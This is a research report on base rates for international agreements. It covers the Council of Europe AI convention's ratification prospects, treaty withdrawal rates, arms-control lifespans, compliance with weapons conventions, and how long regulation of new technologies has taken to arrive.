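Ministers adopted the convention in May 2024, and it opened for signature in September. Drafting took 21 months, less than the average for multilateral agreements, but five years had passed since the preparatory committee began. The convention does not cover national defence and largely exempts research on AI systems not yet available for use, so its entry into force would not amount to a limit on AI development.

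The EU ratified the convention 20 months after signing it and two months after the European Parliament gave its approval. As of late October 2026, no one else had ratified it. To enter into force, the convention needs four more ratifications, at least three of them from the Council of Europe's 46 member states.

There are fewer than 46 likely candidates. None of the EU's 27 member states has signed separately, according to the Dutch Treaty Database, and 15 of the 19 other members have signed. The government of Switzerland, one of the 15, decided in February 2025 to ratify. According to *Artificial intelligence*, a page from the Swiss communications regulator OFCOM, the government does not plan to open a public consultation on the necessary legislation until spring 2027. Parliament can consider a bill only after that.

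The forecast depends heavily on the reference class. At the hazard rates for environmental treaties, it would take more than a decade for three of those 19 states to ratify. But the Council of Europe's convention on cybercrime, which had the same threshold of five ratifications including three member states, opened for signature in November 2001 and took effect 2.6 years later, in July 2004.

The cybercrime convention is the closer match, since it came from the same organisation and also dealt with a new technology. The environmental rates include many countries with no stake in the treaty, while most of the 19 states have already signed the AI convention. However, one case is weak evidence, and the cybercrime convention did not have the EU ratifying in place of its members. To match the cybercrime convention's pace, the AI convention would need all four missing ratifications by the end of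 2026, which is unlikely because it gained only one in its first two years.

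## How often do states leave agreements, and how long do agreements last?

States seldom leave multilateral agreements. From 1945 to 2010, fewer than 1% of ratifications ended with a state withdrawing while the other members stayed. But agreements can also expire, or their members can replace or abandon them. None of the six agreements in which the United States and the Soviet Union or Russia limited their nuclear weapons and missile defences is still in force.

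### Four counts of withdrawals

In *Damaged Relations*, Schmidt used United Nations treaty records to count 74,255 ratifications of 2,579 multilateral treaties and 572 unilateral exits between 1945 and 2010. Exits were therefore about 0.8% of ratifications. In a unilateral exit, one state leaves and the treaty still binds the others, so the count omits treaties that members ended together, such as the Warsaw Pact in 1991.

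That figure is a share of all ratifications, some of them decades old by 2010 and others very recent, so it is not a yearly rate. If the average ratification had been in force for 20 years, for example, the withdrawal rate would be about 0.04% a year. Even at that rate, a treaty with 180 members would lose one member about every 14 years.

Exits also cluster, because one state's departure makes others more likely. Only 222 of the 572 exits were the first from a given treaty, so more than 90% of the treaties had no exits of this kind.

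Bang-Jensen's doctoral thesis, *Principled and Pragmatic Exit* (University of Washington, 2022), searched all publicly registered treaties and found more than 4,800 withdrawals between 1919 and 2019, over eight times Schmidt's total. The extra 35 years cannot explain a gap that large. Part of the difference probably comes from what counts as leaving. For example, a state that ratifies a revised labour convention usually leaves the older version automatically, which one researcher might count as a withdrawal and another as an update.

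Her results also show that states can leave agreements without turning against cooperation. Canada, Sweden, the Netherlands and Japan were among the states most prone to leave treaties, even relative to the number they had joined. Countries with strong women's and workers' rights were more likely than others to leave early labour conventions that restricted women's work in the name of protecting them.

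Von Borzyskowski and Vabulas (2026), in *Why do Countries Walk Away from International Organizations?*, report 387 withdrawals from international organisations between 1914 and 2022, or three to four a year. They included only organisations with a founding treaty, at least three member states, a secretariat and regular meetings, which excludes most arms control agreements. They found cases mainly through news reports, so they may have missed departures that attracted no coverage.

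Heinkelmann-Wild's *After Exit* (2021) uses the broadest definition and lists 115 US withdrawals from multilateral agreements and organisations between 1945 and 2020. It includes "soft" exits, in which the United States signed an agreement but declined to ratify it, or stayed in an organisation but cut off all its funding. For example, it lists the nuclear test ban treaty under 1999, when the Senate rejected it. Schmidt's count would leave that treaty out because the United States never ratified it.

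| Count | Period | Withdrawals | What counts as a withdrawal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Schmidt | 1945–2010 | 572 | One state leaves a multilateral treaty that still binds the others |
| Bang-Jensen | 1919–2019 | More than 4,800 | A state leaves any publicly registered treaty |
| Von Borzyskowski and Vabulas | 1914–2022 | 387 | A state leaves a formal international organisation |
| Heinkelmann-Wild | 1945–2020 | 115 | The United States leaves, declines to ratify or stops all funding |

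Of these totals, only Schmidt's comes with the number of memberships that could have ended, which a forecaster needs to calculate a rate.

### Threats, returns and clusters

Von Borzyskowski and Vabulas report that, by some calculations, states do not carry out about 90% of their threats to leave international organisations. They see withdrawal mainly as a last-resort bargaining tactic. In 2018 the first Trump administration said it would leave the Universal Postal Union, which sets the terms for international mail, but it won lower costs for the United States and cancelled the withdrawal before the waiting period ended. States were most likely to leave when their policy preferences had moved away from other members' or when they were losing power. Populism and nationalism had no systematic effect.

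A formal announcement of withdrawal is a much stronger signal than a threat. An earlier paper, *When do member state withdrawals lead to the death of international organizations?* (von Borzyskowski and Vabulas, 2024), reports more than 400 announced withdrawals over almost the same period. If the two totals cover the same events, governments carried out most of the withdrawals they announced. A forecaster could therefore start with about a 10% chance of withdrawal after a president threatens to leave, but should go much higher once the government has given notice.

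About half of the states that left an organisation later returned. The eventual share may be higher, since recent leavers have had less time to come back. The United States left UNESCO, the UN's cultural and scientific agency, at the end of 1984 and returned in 2003, then left in 2018 and returned in 2023. It is due to leave again on 31 December 2026. Because returning can take this long, the 50% figure is of little use for forecasting whether a state will return within two years.

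Most withdrawals involve one state with its own complaint, but a powerful state's exit can lead others to leave. After the United Kingdom left the UN Industrial Development Organization in 2012, eight more countries followed by 2017. A shared threat can also prompt several states to leave. Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania, Finland and Poland, which all border Russia, left the treaty banning anti-personnel mines within about two months of one another in the winter of 2025–26. Exits, like ratifications, are therefore not independent.

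In a survival analysis of 532 organisations, von Borzyskowski and Vabulas found that withdrawals in general did not raise the risk that an organisation would cease to operate, but the departure of founding members did. Yet more than a third of all international organisations have ended, many because a successor took over. A low rate of withdrawal is therefore weak evidence that an agreement will last.

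### Nuclear and naval arms agreements

Of the six agreements between the United States and the Soviet Union or Russia, the interim agreement from the first Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT I) capped the number of long-range missile launchers. The Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty restricted defences against such missiles. The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty banned a whole class of ground-launched missiles. The Strategic Arms Reduction Treaty (START) and its two successors cut long-range nuclear forces. The table also includes the Washington Naval Treaty, in which five powers limited their warships.

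| Agreement | In force | Years | How it ended |
|---|---|---|---|
| Washington Naval Treaty | 1923–1936 | 13 | Japan gave notice, which ended it for everyone |
| SALT I interim agreement | 1972–1977 | 5 | Expired |
| ABM Treaty | 1972–2002 | 30 | The United States withdrew |
| INF Treaty | 1988–2019 | 31 | The United States withdrew |
| START | 1994–2009 | 15 | Expired |
| Strategic Offensive Reductions Treaty | 2003–2011 | 8 | New START replaced it |
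| New START | 2011–2026 | 15 | Expired after one extension |

The median lifespan of the six nuclear agreements is 15 years. Two of the six ended because the United States withdrew. In Schmidt's data, fewer than 10% of treaties lost any member through a unilateral exit.

The comparison is rough, because Schmidt counted only multilateral treaties and most of those were still in force when his data ended. But there are reasons to expect a real difference. These agreements restricted weapons that each side might have needed against the other, so a violation or a new technology could quickly make membership look dangerous. States outside the agreements also influenced decisions to leave. President George W. Bush said the United States needed to leave the ABM Treaty to defend itself against terrorists and "rogue-state" missiles. The Trump administration left the INF Treaty after accusing Russia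 of breaking it, and also complained that China, which had never joined, was free to build the missiles the treaty banned.

This seems to conflict with Bang-Jensen's finding that states leave security agreements less often than economic, labour or environmental ones, but most members of multilateral security treaties have given up something they did not plan to build. North Korea is the only state to have announced its withdrawal from the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, which has about 190 members, and no state has left the Biological Weapons Convention. "Security agreements" is therefore too broad a reference class for a treaty that would restrain the leading powers in a technology they are developing.

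The six nuclear agreements were in force for a combined 104 years and ended in two withdrawals, a hazard of about 1.9% a year. If the rate were steady, the chance of a withdrawal within five years would be:

1 − (1 − 0.019)^5 ≈ 0.09, or 9%.

With so few cases, one more or one fewer withdrawal would change the 9% rate to about 14% or 5%. The rate also varied over time, since both withdrawals came after the treaties had been in force for almost 30 years or longer. A forecaster could reasonably estimate less than 9% for the first five years of a similar treaty, if relations between its members were no worse than those between Washington and Moscow.

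### US withdrawals

The United States left or abandoned multilateral institutions about 1.5 times a year between 1945 and 2020, by Heinkelmann-Wild's broad definition. His *ExitUS Dataset* describes an updated version of the data, with more than 160 cases through 2024. He found that exits were not confined to recent decades or to presidents who preferred to act alone. Barack Obama's administration, for example, stopped funding UNESCO in 2011.

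Heinkelmann-Wild also compared each institution in the ten years before and after the US exit, or as much of that period as he could observe. He classed an institution as resilient if its membership, its members' commitment and its meetings all held steady or grew. About 65% were resilient, with 80% of organisations and 55% of agreements meeting the standard. The predicted chance of resilience was 29 percentage points lower for institutions that could achieve little without the United States or that it actively worked against. An AI agreement would probably fall into this group, because several of the leading AI companies are based in the United States.

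The Paris Agreement shows why the share of members that leave can be misleading. The United States is the only one of its roughly 195 members to have withdrawn, which makes the exit rate about 0.5%, but the United States is the world's second-largest emitter. President Trump announced the first withdrawal in June 2017. Members could not give notice until three years after the agreement entered into force, and then had to wait another year, so the exit took effect only on 4 November 2020, the day after the next presidential election. The United States rejoined under President Biden in early 2021. Trump gave notice again in January 2025, and the second exit took effect a year later.

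On 7 January 2026, Trump announced that the United States would leave 66 international bodies. Von Borzyskowski and Vabulas found that only a handful of them met their definition of a formal organisation, including the International Tropical Timber Organization and the International Lead and Zinc Study Group. The United States belongs to about 90 such organisations. Most of the other bodies from outside the UN system were forums, coalitions, funds or programmes. A few of the 66, such as the United Nations University, have no member states, so the United States had no membership to give up. If all 66 had been formal organisations, the announcement would equal 17% of all withdrawals from such organisations since 1914.

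The most important item on the list was the 1992 climate convention, the parent treaty of the Paris Agreement. Withdrawal takes effect a year after formal notice, so the United States could not leave before January 2027. Most of the formal organisations von Borzyskowski and Vabulas studied have waiting periods of six months to a year, during which a government can withdraw its notice. The United States did this with the World Health Organization in January 2021, but gave notice again in 2025 and left in January 2026. A forecaster should therefore treat the 66 items on the list as announcements, and check each body's rules before counting an exit.

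### Do treaties last longer than executive agreements?

US treaties that went through the Senate have lasted longer than executive agreements. A survival analysis of 7,966 agreements that the United States concluded between 1982 and 2012 found that treaties were less likely than executive agreements to drop off the State Department's list of agreements in force in any given year. The difference remained after adjusting for the subject, the partner country and the president. One possible explanation is that the effort of winning a two-thirds vote in the Senate signals a more serious commitment.

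Koremenos (2019), in *Duration ≠ Seriousness of Commitment*, objects that the analysis left out how long each agreement was meant to last. In a random sample of 234 international agreements, she found that most had a limited term by design, and that limited terms were far more common in US executive agreements than in US treaties. The United States and Taiwan, for example, made four successive food aid agreements by 1967, changing the products and quantities each time. A survival analysis would count several agreements as having ended, even though they formed one continuous arrangement.

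She also argues that an expiry date can make demanding commitments possible. Coffee exporters accepted quotas in 1962 partly because they could renegotiate them later, and Brazil's share fell from 39.2% to 30.8% by 1983. A vague treaty may last indefinitely because it requires little.

Her objection weakens the case that Senate approval itself makes an agreement durable. So do the ABM and INF treaties, which the Senate approved but which ended when a president withdrew. But the United States also left the 2015 nuclear deal with Iran, which President Obama made without a Senate vote, in less than three years. These cases are too few to settle the question. For forecasting how long a particular agreement will last, the expiry date in its text is a better starting point than its legal form.

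### Exit clauses and notice periods

An exit clause lets a state leave an agreement lawfully and publicly without the other members' permission. Opinio Juris' *In Praise of Treaty Denunciations* (2005) takes this definition from the legal scholar Laurence Helfer. His article *Exiting Treaties* describes such clauses as pervasive. About 70% of agreements in a random sample from the UN treaty collection have one. If a treaty has no exit clause, international law generally doesn't allow a member to leave without the others' consent, unless the parties intended to allow it or the nature of the treaty implies that they did.

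Arms control treaties often allow withdrawal only if "extraordinary events" have endangered a country's supreme interests. In practice, the withdrawing government judges for itself whether this has happened.

Other members may dispute that judgement. North Korea gave notice in 1993 that it would leave the Non-Proliferation Treaty, suspended that notice shortly before it took effect, and announced its withdrawal again in 2003. Many members still do not recognise the exit.

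The notice a state must give before leaving an agreement varies widely. The Chemical Weapons Convention requires 90 days, the ABM Treaty and START required six months, and the Outer Space Treaty requires a year. In *Exit, No Exit*, Koremenos and Nau (2010) compared the notice periods of 86 agreements and found that about seven in ten required at least four months.

A clause that makes leaving easier can make joining more attractive. *How withdrawal provisions affect multilateral environmental agreement* (2020) describes such a clause as insurance for a government that fears others will leave or circumstances will change. A long notice period protects the remaining members from a sudden exit. It also helps forecasters, because if a treaty requires 12 months' notice and no member has given it, none can lawfully leave under that clause within the next 12 months.

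### Proposed terms for an AI agreement

An agreement to limit AI would need rules for ending the limits once development became safe enough, but past treaties offer little guidance. Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, surveyed treaties on nuclear and biological weapons, warships, the climate and the ozone layer. None set conditions for declaring its purpose fulfilled and ending the whole treaty. Their exit rules mainly covered a state that wanted to leave while the treaty was still in force.

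Finke assumes that China and the members of NATO agree to cap the computing power used to train an AI model. He proposes a five-year term, during which a new organisation would work out the conditions for raising the cap. Those conditions would have to address AI systems escaping human control, catastrophic misuse and severe social disruption. If the parties could not agree on them in time, they could extend the agreement by two years or end it.

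A member could also withdraw after extraordinary events with four months' notice. Finke bases the notice period on the fastest construction of a large AI data centre so far, which took about four months. If a country outside the agreement began building one, members would have time to respond. But a member planning to break away could use the same four months to build its own. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) instead proposes an agreement of unlimited duration with 12 months' notice for withdrawal, so that a departing state has time to reassure the others that it will not build dangerous systems.

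Under Finke's terms, failure to renew might be a bigger risk than withdrawal. Four fixed-term nuclear agreements reached their first expiry date: the SALT I interim agreement, START, New START and the Non-Proliferation Treaty. Governments formally extended only New START, for five years, and the Non-Proliferation Treaty, indefinitely. Four cases are too few for a reliable rate, but they suggest that forecasters should estimate the chance of renewal separately, rather than assume that an agreement that keeps all its members for five years will continue into a sixth.

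## Do states comply with the agreements they stay in?

States seem to meet most of their treaty obligations, but nobody has measured an overall rate. Where researchers can check, compliance depends heavily on how much a treaty requires. For example, nearly every non-nuclear member of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty has accepted international safeguards, but the Soviet Union ran a very large biological weapons programme for years after joining the convention that banned it.

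### Compliance, effect and results

A state complies with a treaty if its conduct meets the terms. The treaty has an effect only if the state would otherwise have acted differently. Even then, the underlying problem may get worse if the terms are too weak or countries outside the treaty offset the gains.

Chayes and Chayes (1993), in *On Compliance*, give the example of the international whaling convention. Its members fully complied with its commission's quotas, but the whale population crashed because the quotas were too high.

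The Kyoto Protocol had a similar record. All 36 countries that took part fully in its first period, from 2008 to 2012, met their emission targets, although nine of them needed credits from other countries to do so. But Russia, Ukraine and several of their neighbours had fallen far below their targets before governments adopted the protocol, because their industries collapsed after 1990, the base year. Global carbon dioxide emissions rose by about half between 1990 and 2012. The 36 countries also exclude Canada, which withdrew when it was on course to miss its target. Counting Canada as a failure gives a compliance rate of 36 out of 37, or 97%.

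A treaty can slow a problem that still gets worse, so measuring its effect requires an estimate of what would have happened without it. Utrecht University's *Global environmental treaties are paralysed* describes a commentary by Rak Kim and Peter Bridgewater, who argue that most international environmental treaties have not been effective. But some of the problems those treaties address might have grown faster without them.

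### Obligations that are easy to check

Compliance is easiest to measure when an agreement requires governments to submit a document, because anyone can see whether they have done so. Members of the Paris Agreement must submit a new climate plan every five years, and only 13 of 195 met the latest deadline of 10 February 2025. The table compares this with two obligations described in the U.S. State Department's *Adherence to and Compliance with Arms Control, Nonproliferation, and Disarmament Agreements* (2025).

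| Obligation | Members that had met it | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Climate plan, by the deadline in February 2025 | 13 of 195 | 7% |
| Climate plan, by the end of September 2025 | 64 of 195 | 33% |
| Climate plan, by the end of the November 2025 climate conference | About 120 of 195 | About 60% |
| Annual report under the Biological Weapons Convention, 2024 | More than 110 of 186 | About 60% |
| Safeguards agreement under the Non-Proliferation Treaty, by 2024 | All but 3 of about 185 | 98% |

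A forecaster who expected members to submit their climate plans on time would have been wrong about 93% of them, though most did submit by the end of the year. The 98% rate for safeguards agreements also includes late compliance, since some members took decades to bring theirs into force. About half of the increase in climate plans between September and November came from one document, the EU's plan, which counts for the EU and its 27 member states.

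Submitting a document does not show that a government is keeping to a treaty's purpose. The United States submitted one of the 13 climate plans that arrived on time, but by the deadline it had given notice that it would leave the agreement. Russia submits its annual biological weapons report, a political commitment rather than a legal duty, but consistently writes that it has "nothing new to declare".

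### Why compliance looks high

Compliance with most treaty obligations is harder to count. Chayes and Chayes quote the legal scholar Louis Henkin's remark that almost all nations observe almost all of their obligations almost all of the time. They point out that nobody seems to have supplied evidence for it, and they doubt that anyone could. Iraq invaded Iran and Kuwait but not Turkey or Jordan, and there is no obvious way to decide whether to count that as two violations out of four or two out of thousands of peaceful days.

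Chayes and Chayes think it reasonable to assume that states tend to comply with their treaties. Governments lack the time to recalculate the costs and benefits of every commitment, so officials follow the established rule unless someone makes a strong case for breaking it. States also help write the treaties they join, and need not join ones that conflict with their interests. When states do fall short, Chayes and Chayes usually blame ambiguous wording, a lack of money or administrative capacity, or social and economic changes beyond the government's control. They recommend technical help, better ways to settle disputes, and more transparency, with little use of sanctions.

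Downs, Rocke and Barsoom reply in *Is the good news about compliance good news about cooperation?* (1996) that compliance looks high because states mostly sign treaties that require little change. They compare this to a school orchestra that still makes few mistakes after its rehearsals are cut, because it has switched to easier music. A school board member who only counts mistakes may wrongly conclude that rehearsals are useless.

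What matters in their account is a treaty's depth, meaning how far it requires states to depart from what they would have done without it. Deeper treaties offer more to a state that cheats, so they need stronger punishment. Suppose that a state gains G from cheating for one period, and that the other members then punish it for T periods, costing it L in each. The state is better off complying if

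G ≤ L × (δ + δ² + … + δ^T)

where δ is the present value of one unit of benefit received a period later. Downs and colleagues use a δ of 0.95. At that value, two periods of punishment can deter a gain of up to 1.85 times L, and punishment that never ends can deter a gain of up to 19 times L.

In their worked example, two countries start with tariffs of 100%. Two periods of retaliation can sustain a treaty that cuts tariffs by 5%. Even permanent retaliation cannot sustain a cut of more than about 37%, because the temptation to cheat grows faster than the benefits of the treaty. The exact figures depend on assumptions about the two economies and on each side noticing cheating after one period. Slower detection would make cheating more attractive.

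Both sides of this dispute accept that observed compliance is high, so the overall rate cannot settle it, but evidence from particular treaties can help. Chayes and Chayes's explanations for noncompliance do not fit the 1999 Gothenburg Protocol on air pollution well. Its wording was clear, its members had enough time to meet their targets, and states with greater political capacity were no more likely to comply. This is only one treaty, however, and its record does not show that stronger enforcement would have helped.

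For forecasting, the selection argument matters even if Chayes and Chayes are right about why states fall short. Suppose, purely for illustration, that nine in ten commitments are easy and states keep 99% of them, while they keep only 60% of the demanding ones. The overall rate is:

0.9 × 0.99 + 0.1 × 0.60 ≈ 0.95, or 95%.

A forecaster who applied that 95% to a demanding treaty would be far too confident. A better approach is to compare what the treaty requires with what each government was planning to do anyway. Downs and colleagues suggest estimating those plans roughly, either from the situation when states signed or by extending the trend from the years before.

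Adding enforcement affects which treaties governments will accept. O'Brien and Gowan (2012), in *What Makes International Agreements Work*, warn that strong enforcement can lead states to reach a shallower agreement, or none at all.

### Do treaties change what states do?

In the broadest attempt to measure treaties' effects, published in *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* in 2022, researchers searched 11 databases and found 224 studies that used statistics to evaluate treaties among more than two countries. They pooled the results of the 82 better-quality studies. Poirier and Hoffman's *Most Existing International Treaties Do Not Work* summarises the findings for policymakers, and Down To Earth's *More harm than good* gives the number of treaties that have penalties for members that do not comply.

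| Subject | Treaties evaluated | With enforcement | Average effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trade and finance | 20 | 9 | Consistently in the intended direction |
| Environment | 5 | 2 | None that the researchers could measure |
| Human rights, humanitarian, maritime and security | 28 | 0 | None that the researchers could measure |

Outside trade and finance, enforcement was the only design feature associated with better results. Procedures for complaints, oversight and transparency made no measurable difference. Treaties negotiated through economic organisations such as the World Trade Organization had measurable effects, while those from United Nations agencies did not. Some evidence suggested that larger negotiating forums produced weaker treaties.

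The result on enforcement is uncertain because only two of the 33 treaties outside trade and finance had any enforcement, and both were environmental. The data cannot show whether enforcement or something else about those two treaties made the difference, and they provide no direct evidence about enforcement in security treaties.

Another weakness is that the method of combining studies mixes up the size of an effect with how precisely it was measured. The studies measured outcomes as different as torture and pollution, so to compare them the researchers converted each result into a Z-statistic, which is the estimated effect divided by its standard error (a measure of the estimate's uncertainty). If one study finds that a treaty cut pollution by 1% with a standard error of 0.25 percentage points, its Z-statistic is 4. If another finds a 20% cut with a standard error of 10 points, its Z-statistic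 is only 2, although the estimated effect is 20 times larger.

Failing to find an effect also doesn't show that there is none. Poirier and Hoffman acknowledge that researchers may have studied some treaties too little or too poorly to detect a benefit. Benefits are especially hard to detect for treaties that almost every country has joined, because few non-members remain for comparison.

Whether human rights treaties appear to improve governments' conduct can depend on how that conduct is measured. Monitoring groups have become stricter over time, so a government can improve its conduct without improving its score. *The Changing Standard of Accountability* (2017) corrects for this and finds that countries that ratify human rights treaties respect those rights more, reversing a common earlier result. Chilton and Posner (2018), in *Treaties and Human Rights*, object that such findings may reflect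 long-term trends that would have continued without the treaties.

An average can also hide effects that occur only in some countries. *Do international human rights treaties improve respect for human rights?* finds that ratification rarely improves human rights everywhere, but is more likely to do so in countries that are more democratic or whose citizens take part in more international nongovernmental organisations.

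Democracy Without Borders' *Most existing international treaties do not work, study concludes* reports that treaties had much smaller effects at ratification than at signing, and none when they entered into force. The researchers infer that the experience of negotiating and signing influences governments more than the legal obligation does. Governments may instead sign once they have already decided to change, as Downs and colleagues would predict. On either explanation, the date of entry into force is a poor guide for forecasting when conduct will change.

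### Biological weapons

Arms control agreements are the closest precedent for a treaty that would stop powerful states from developing a technology they want. The Biological Weapons Convention, opened for signature in 1972, banned the development, production and stockpiling of biological weapons but provided no inspectors to check that members complied.

The Soviet Union joined the Biological Weapons Convention in 1975 and was one of its three official custodians. It secretly expanded its biological weapons programme, which came to employ tens of thousands of people. In 1979 anthrax leaked from a military laboratory in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people, and the Soviet government blamed contaminated meat. The United States first reported Soviet violations to Congress in January 1984. In April 1992, 17 years after the Soviet Union joined, Russia's president, Boris Yeltsin, confirmed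 that the programme had existed.

A researcher counting violations in 1978 would probably have recorded the Soviet Union as compliant. Counts of known violations are therefore minimums, and they are least reliable for recent years because investigators have had less time to uncover cheating.

The State Department's April 2025 assessment distinguishes a violation, where the US government has determined that a state broke its obligations, from a compliance concern, where the facts or the law remain uncertain. It lists Russia and North Korea as violators and China and Iran as compliance concerns. On Russia, it concludes that the Soviet programme "was absorbed, not dismantled". Two violators among 186 members is about 1%, or about 2% with China and Iran included. But, as with withdrawals from security treaties, the rate mostly reflects members that had no such weapons to give up.

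These judgements also come from a single government with its own interests. The United States has extensive intelligence to draw on, but it keeps some of its findings secret, and it judged that it had met all its own arms control obligations in 2024. States often reject its accusations. For example, the Star Tribune reported that China has denied a US claim that it carried out a nuclear test.

One state's violation can also change how others behave. After finding Russia in breach of New START, the United States stopped giving Russia the data and notifications the treaty required and stopped facilitating inspections. It described these steps as lawful countermeasures and kept to the treaty's limits on weapons. A forecaster who treated the two countries' compliance as independent would have underestimated the chance that both would stop cooperating on verification.

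### Chemical weapons

Inspectors from the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons check compliance with the Chemical Weapons Convention, which has been in force since 1997. Eight member states declared stockpiles totalling more than 72,000 tonnes, and by July 2023 inspectors had verified that all of them had been destroyed.

Russia and the United States took much longer to destroy their declared weapons than the Chemical Weapons Convention allowed. The deadline was April 2007, or April 2012 with an extension. Russia finished in 2017 and the United States on 7 July 2023, more than 11 years after the extended deadline. Under a strict count, both would be recorded as missing the deadline, although the convention achieved its aim for the declared weapons. In the whaling case, by contrast, the members met the terms but the problem got worse.

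Inspectors under the Chemical Weapons Convention could verify only the stocks they knew about. Syria joined the convention in 2013 and declared a stockpile, but its forces went on to use chlorine and the nerve agent sarin. Western governments hold Russia responsible for poisoning the former spy Sergei Skripal in 2018 and the opposition leader Alexei Navalny in 2020 with Novichok nerve agents. *U.S. Cites Arms Control Compliance Concerns* (Hernández and Quinn, 2022) reports that the State Department's 2022 assessment concluded that Iran, Myanmar, Russia and Syria had all failed to uphold their commitments.

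Inspection appears to have made violations easier to expose. Within about a year after Syria joined, the organisation's investigators confirmed that a toxic chemical had been used there, and two years later a joint investigation with the United Nations blamed government forces. The comparison with the Soviet programme is somewhat unfair, because an attack with victims is easier to detect than secret production. An AI treaty might face the harder problem of detecting secret work, since a country could train a prohibited model without harming anyone at first.

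Four violators among 193 members is about 2%. But the United States accuses two of the eight states that declared stockpiles, Russia and Syria, which is 25%. For a treaty that restrains the leading AI powers, the eight are the better reference class because they had weapons to give up. With so few cases, one more violator would raise the rate to 38% and one fewer would cut it to 13%. These percentages cover the whole period since 1997 and are not yearly rates.

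## How long after a new technology does binding regulation follow?

Governments have usually taken years or decades to regulate a new technology, but nobody has measured a reliable average. For the eight technologies in the table below, the median time from invention to a major US federal rule is 23 years, ranging from four to 80. The median is seven years when counted from first wide use.

Regulatory lag is the time between a technology's arrival and the first binding rule aimed at it. Legal scholars treat it as part of the "pacing problem", the difficulty of making law as fast as engineers make new products. According to *Law Proofing the Future* (2026), this problem leaves lawmakers choosing between acting without enough facts and not acting at all. Wording a law broadly to cover future technologies does not always help. The US Congress tried to write the 1976 Copyright Act to suit any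 technology, but home video recorders and streaming still led to disputes that lawmakers had not foreseen.

### Where the count starts and stops

A regulatory lag can start at a technology's invention, its first wide sale or its first recognised harm. Invention is often the easiest to date, but a lag counted from it may be a poor measure of how quickly lawmakers act. Kolacz and Quintavalla argue in *The Conduit between Technological Change and Regulation* that a technology gives governments a reason to regulate only once it disturbs society in a way that existing law cannot handle. Printing presses appeared in Europe around 1439, but apart from a crude form of copyright in Venice, copyright legislation began with a British statute of 1710. Kolacz and Quintavalla attribute the delay partly to slow distribution and the difficulty of making money from printing, so the 270-year lag reflects the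 market for books as well as the speed of lawmakers.

The date of recognised harm depends on whose harm counts and how much evidence is enough. In October 1924, five of the 49 workers at a New Jersey plant that processed the lead additive for petrol died, and 35 others showed serious neurological symptoms, according to the Library of Congress (2022). But Our World in Data dates the first clinical studies of leaded petrol's toxic effects to 1969. The US Environmental Protection Agency issued its first standards for reducing lead in petrol in 1973, so the lag is 49 years if counted from the deaths and four if counted from the studies. Industry contributed to the delay. According to the European Environment Agency, companies claimed that the lead in people's bodies was normal, until independent scientists showed in the 1960s and 1970s that levels were hundreds of times higher than before the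 industrial revolution.

The time from a new technology to binding regulation can be measured to the date a government adopts a rule, the date people have to obey it, or the date officials start enforcing it. In May 2014, the EU adopted rules on high-frequency trading, in which computers buy and sell shares within fractions of a second, but the rules did not apply until January 2018, after a one-year postponement. The US Congress first made breaking into certain computers a federal crime in 1984, but the first large nationwide crackdown on hackers came in 1990. For US medical products, *The Impact of US Medical Product Regulatory Complexity on Innovation* (Daizadeh, 2022) notes that nobody knows the average time between a new law and the official guidance on how to follow it.

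A government can also regulate a technology several times, each time more strictly. The European Environment Agency's *Asbestos* recounts that a British factory inspector described the dangers of asbestos dust in 1898. The UK introduced dust controls in 1931, banned two of the main types of asbestos in 1986 and banned the third in 1999. The lag from the first warning is therefore 33, 88 or 101 years, depending on which regulation is counted.

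### Eight technologies

The table uses US federal rules as the end point throughout, so that differences between countries aren't mistaken for differences between technologies.

| Technology | Invention | Wide sale or use | Recognised harm | US federal rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cars | 1886, Benz's patent | 1908, Ford Model T | 1899, first recorded US death | 1966, safety standards law |
| Aviation | 1903, first powered flight | 1919, sales of surplus military aircraft | 1908, first death in a powered aeroplane | 1926, Air Commerce Act |
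| Leaded petrol | 1921, discovery of the additive | 1923, first sale | 1924, deaths of workers | 1973, first limits on lead |
| Computer intrusion | 1961, first shared computers | 1977, mass-market personal computers | 1983, break-ins at laboratories and hospitals | 1984, first computer crime law |
| Recombinant DNA | 1972, first spliced molecules | 1982, genetically engineered insulin | 1974, scientists' public warning | 1976, rules for funded research |
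| Social media | 1997, SixDegrees | 2006, Facebook opens to the public | 2006, House vote on online predators | 2025, law on removing intimate images |
| High-frequency trading | 1998, rules allowing electronic exchanges | 2005, rapid growth | 2010, "flash crash" in share prices | 2010, controls on market access |
| Consumer drones | 2010, first popular camera drone | 2013, DJI Phantom | 2015, crash at the White House | 2015, registration rule |

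Binding regulation followed a median of 23 years after invention, seven years after wide use and ten years after recognised harm. The ten-year figure is not typical, because four of the eight lags from recognised harm are two years or less and the other four are 18 years or more. The rule on recombinant DNA (genetic material combined from different organisms) came six years before the first product went on sale, but it bound only laboratories with federal funding.

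Several entries depend on judgement. In 1919 Congress made it a federal crime to take stolen cars across state lines, and counting that law would cut the lag for cars from 80 years to 33. A senator introduced a computer crime bill in 1977, so someone had recognised the problem before the break-ins of 1983. For social media, a 1998 law on children's privacy already covered some websites, and a 2024 law targeted TikTok's Chinese ownership.

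Other governments often acted first. The UK set a speed limit for light motor vehicles in 1896. It adopted broad aviation rules in 1920, six years before the United States, and a 1911 act had already let ministers ban flights over particular areas. New York City banned leaded petrol in 1924 but lifted the ban a few years later. Sweden outlawed unauthorised access to computer data in 1973, UK rules on small unmanned aircraft took effect in January 2010, and Germany passed a law on illegal posts on social media in 2017. Using these earlier rules for six of the eight technologies cuts the median lag between invention and regulation from 23 years to nine. A forecast of when the first government will act should therefore assume a much shorter lag than a forecast about a particular government.

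### What researchers have measured

The broadest dataset covers countries' responses to products that turned out to be harmful. *Asbestos, leaded petrol, and other aberrations* (Coad, Biggi and Giuliani, 2021) uses hand-collected data on when countries banned leaded petrol, asbestos, the pesticide DDT, smoking in public places and plastic bags, and when they made drivers wear seat belts. Richer countries often did not act earlier than poorer ones, and countries that were early to ban one product were not reliably early with another. A government that moved quickly on asbestos, for example, will not necessarily be quick to regulate AI.

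Our World in Data's *Global phase-out of leaded petrol in road vehicles* (2021) lists Japan as the first country to ban leaded petrol completely, in 1986, and Algeria as the last, in 2021. But the dataset lacks exact dates for some countries, and Energy Voice puts Japan's phase-out in 1980. Energy Voice also reports that 117 countries, about 60% of the world's total, still used leaded petrol in 2002, so the median country stopped in 2002 or later, at least 78 years after the deaths in New Jersey.

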